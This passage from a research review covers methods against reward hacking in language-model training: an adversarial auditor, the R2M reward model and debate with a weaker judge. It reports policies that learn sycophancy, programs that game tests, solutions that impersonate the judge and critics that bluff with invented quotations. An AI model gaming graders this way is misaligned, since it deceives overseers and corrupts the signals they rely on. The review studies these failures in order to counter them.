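Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, leave the reward model as it is and train an auditor to spot exploits. A "hacker" policy tries to earn high scores without alerting the auditor, while the auditor learns to tell its exploits from good answers using the reward model's internal activations. The auditor outputs a probability that an answer is genuine. In ordinary training, the policy then receives

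reward = reward model's score × (auditor's probability)^γ

Among high-scoring answers, Beigi and colleagues measured an average score of 0.91 and an average probability of 0.89 for genuine answers, compared with 0.89 and 0.21 for exploits. The reward model's scores alone therefore barely distinguished the two. With γ at 2, an answer with the genuine averages keeps a reward of 0.72, while an exploit with the average values gets only 0.04.

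They compared the auditor with Bukharin and colleagues' retraining method and with retraining the reward model on the hacker's answers. The table gives the results for Llama 3.1 8B.

| Training | Sycophancy rate | Programs that game the tests | Programs that pass held-out tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 34.1% | 3.8% | 31.6% |
| Ordinary reward model | 67.6% | 56.9% | 37.1% |
| Reward model retrained by Bukharin and colleagues' method | 47.6% | 36.4% | 37.3% |
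| Reward model retrained on the hacker's answers | 43.1% | 32.3% | 36.8% |
| Ordinary reward model with auditor | 36.4% | 18.4% | 38.4% |

Retraining on adversarial answers reduced hacking substantially, but it stayed well above the starting policy's level. GPT-4 judged which programs had gamed the tests, so the hacking column depends on another AI model. Scores on the held-out tests, which are independent of the reward model and the auditor, improved slightly with the auditor.

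Beigi and colleagues describe retraining as a one-time fix that a policy can eventually get around, and the auditor as continuous protection. But they freeze the auditor while the policy trains, so the reward model and auditor together are still a fixed grader. They argue that an auditor trained against a determined hacker can withstand the milder pressure of ordinary training. That is plausible as long as the policy is no better than the hacker at finding exploits. A much more capable policy would require training a new hacker and auditor.

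The auditor also had trouble with exploits unlike those it had trained on. An auditor trained on sycophancy detected padded answers fairly well, and vice versa. But on gamed programs, auditors trained on either of these ranked a genuine answer above an exploit only 55% to 58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

### Reward models that use the policy's internal states

Retraining a whole reward model after every step would take too much compute. Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, update only a small part of it. Their method, R2M, feeds the policy's internal activations into the reward model's final layers, then adjusts those layers after each training step. For each prompt, the policy writes a group of answers. R2M treats the highest-scoring answer as preferred to the lowest-scoring one and trains on that pair, without new human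 labels.

The reported gains are large. On AlpacaEval 2, where an AI judge compares answers to general prompts, a Llama 3 8B policy won 34.5% of comparisons after an adjustment for length. The same training with a frozen reward model gave 28.4%, and the untrained policy won 22.9%. The reward model's accuracy on held-out preferences also rose, from 72.3% to 78.6%.

It isn't obvious how a reward model can become more accurate by learning from its own scores, because if it scores a bad answer highest, the update reinforces that mistake. Huang and colleagues attribute the improvement to information about preferences in the policy's activations. Their controls support this, because replacing the activations with random noise reduced the win rate to 25.4%.

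Another control shows that updating the reward model can be worse than leaving it frozen. When the researchers updated only its scoring layer, using the reward model's own scores but not the policy's activations, the win rate on summaries was 66.9%, compared with 75.3% for a frozen reward model and 81.6% for R2M.

R2M's policies also earned higher rewards and moved further from their starting point. Huang and colleagues interpret this as more effective training, but overoptimization would produce the same pattern. The benchmark results favour their interpretation, though most of the judges were AI models, which may share the reward model's preferences. The experiments don't show whether R2M would keep working in much longer training, when the policy has had time to find answers that the reward model confidently overrates.

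### Debate before a weaker judge

In 2018 Irving and colleagues proposed debate, in which two AI systems argue against each other and a judge who can't check the answer alone decides which is right. The hope is that a flaw is easier to point out than to hide. Most early studies tested debate without training the debaters. In experiments with human judges, debate helped when the debaters were skilled people but not when they were GPT-4.

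*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) trained the debaters on difficult mathematics problems, with Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a frozen judge. The judge solved 67% of the held-out problems itself. The policy, a version of the larger Gemini 2.5 Flash, started slightly below that level but soon overtook the judge. Developers might similarly use an older model to grade its successor.

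In the debates, the policy writes a solution and then, with different instructions, a short critique of it. The judge reads both and votes eight times on whether the final answer is correct. If six votes accept the answer, the solver earns 0.75 and the critic 0.25. Training improves both roles at once. A program compares the answers with the correct ones but never supplies reward, so the final evaluation is more independent than in any of the experiments above.

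Without a critic, the policy learned to fool the judge. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell from a peak of 72.6%. When training was 30% complete, about 90% of its solutions contained comments that impersonated the judge or a critic. The judge's own analysis shrank from about 3,000 words to 500.

With a critic, the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth held roughly steady for much longer. Accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed close to that level. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap. Avoiding a decline matters more than raising the peak slightly, because a developer without correct answers to check against wouldn't know when to stop training.

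Training the critic alongside the solver seems to have been essential. In preliminary experiments with frozen critics, debate did no better than training without a critic. This fits the updated-grader claim, since the judge never changed but the critic assisting it was updated along with the solver.

The critic's reward also came from the judge, so the critic could learn to fool the judge too. In early experiments without a word limit, critiques grew much longer and the critic won almost every debate, because the judge favoured length. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this, but they also stop a critic from explaining a subtle error. Kenton and colleagues think debate training without such restrictions probably leads to hacking the judge by default. They cite a similar study by Wells and colleagues in which accuracy rose but the critic learned to win with spurious objections.

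Kenton and colleagues also weakened the judge by turning off its hidden reasoning and limiting its responses to fewer than 50 words. The critic then often bluffed, for example by inventing quotations from the solution, and the judge tended to believe it. When the solver could reply to the critique, the weakened judge was almost as accurate as the normal judge with one critique. A reply made no difference with the normal judge. Extra rounds of debate can therefore partly make up for a weak judge, at least when the judge can check the disputed point.

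Another experiment suggests that the judge limits how much a critic can help. The researchers trained a critic with the correct answers, and it learned to classify solutions accurately. But when they rewarded it for convincing the judge of the truth, it improved only slowly, and the judge often didn't accept that a wrong solution was wrong. In such cases, better critics can't help much, and the developer needs a judge that recognizes a good argument. This may be harder outside mathematics, because a critic there can't always point to a line that the judge can recalculate.

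### Errors that fresh labels don't correct

If labelers prefer a persuasive wrong answer to a plain correct one 60% of the time, the Bradley–Terry model that best fits their choices scores the wrong answer 0.41 points higher. Collecting more comparisons from them doesn't correct this. Training can also make people more likely to approve of wrong answers, so later rounds may contain more labels that favor them than the first round did.

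Wang and colleagues hypothesize in their survey that a policy and its grader may develop the same blind spots as they adapt to each other. This would explain how a series of updates, each successful by the updated grader's scores, could leave some errors uncorrected. Testing the hypothesis requires an evaluator that is not part of this process, such as the answer checker in the debate experiment or experts with enough time.

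The loop also needs new labels before the policy has exploited the grader's latest errors too far. Wang's policies substantially fooled four AI judges after 14 to 49 steps. If a grader needed an update every 50 steps, and each update took 1,000 comparisons, as in Wolf and colleagues' simulation, a run as long as DeepSeek's 10,400-step training of R1-Zero would need about 208,000 comparisons. That is about 3,500 hours of work at one minute per comparison, which a large company can easily afford, but more than 800 years of work if each comparison takes an expert a full day.

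R2M, adversarial retraining and debate avoid this cost by getting their training signals from models, which makes them fast enough to keep up with the policy. However, none of them can correct an error that all the models involved fail to detect. Human labels can correct some of those errors if people recognize them, but the labels become slower and more expensive to collect as the work gets harder to judge.
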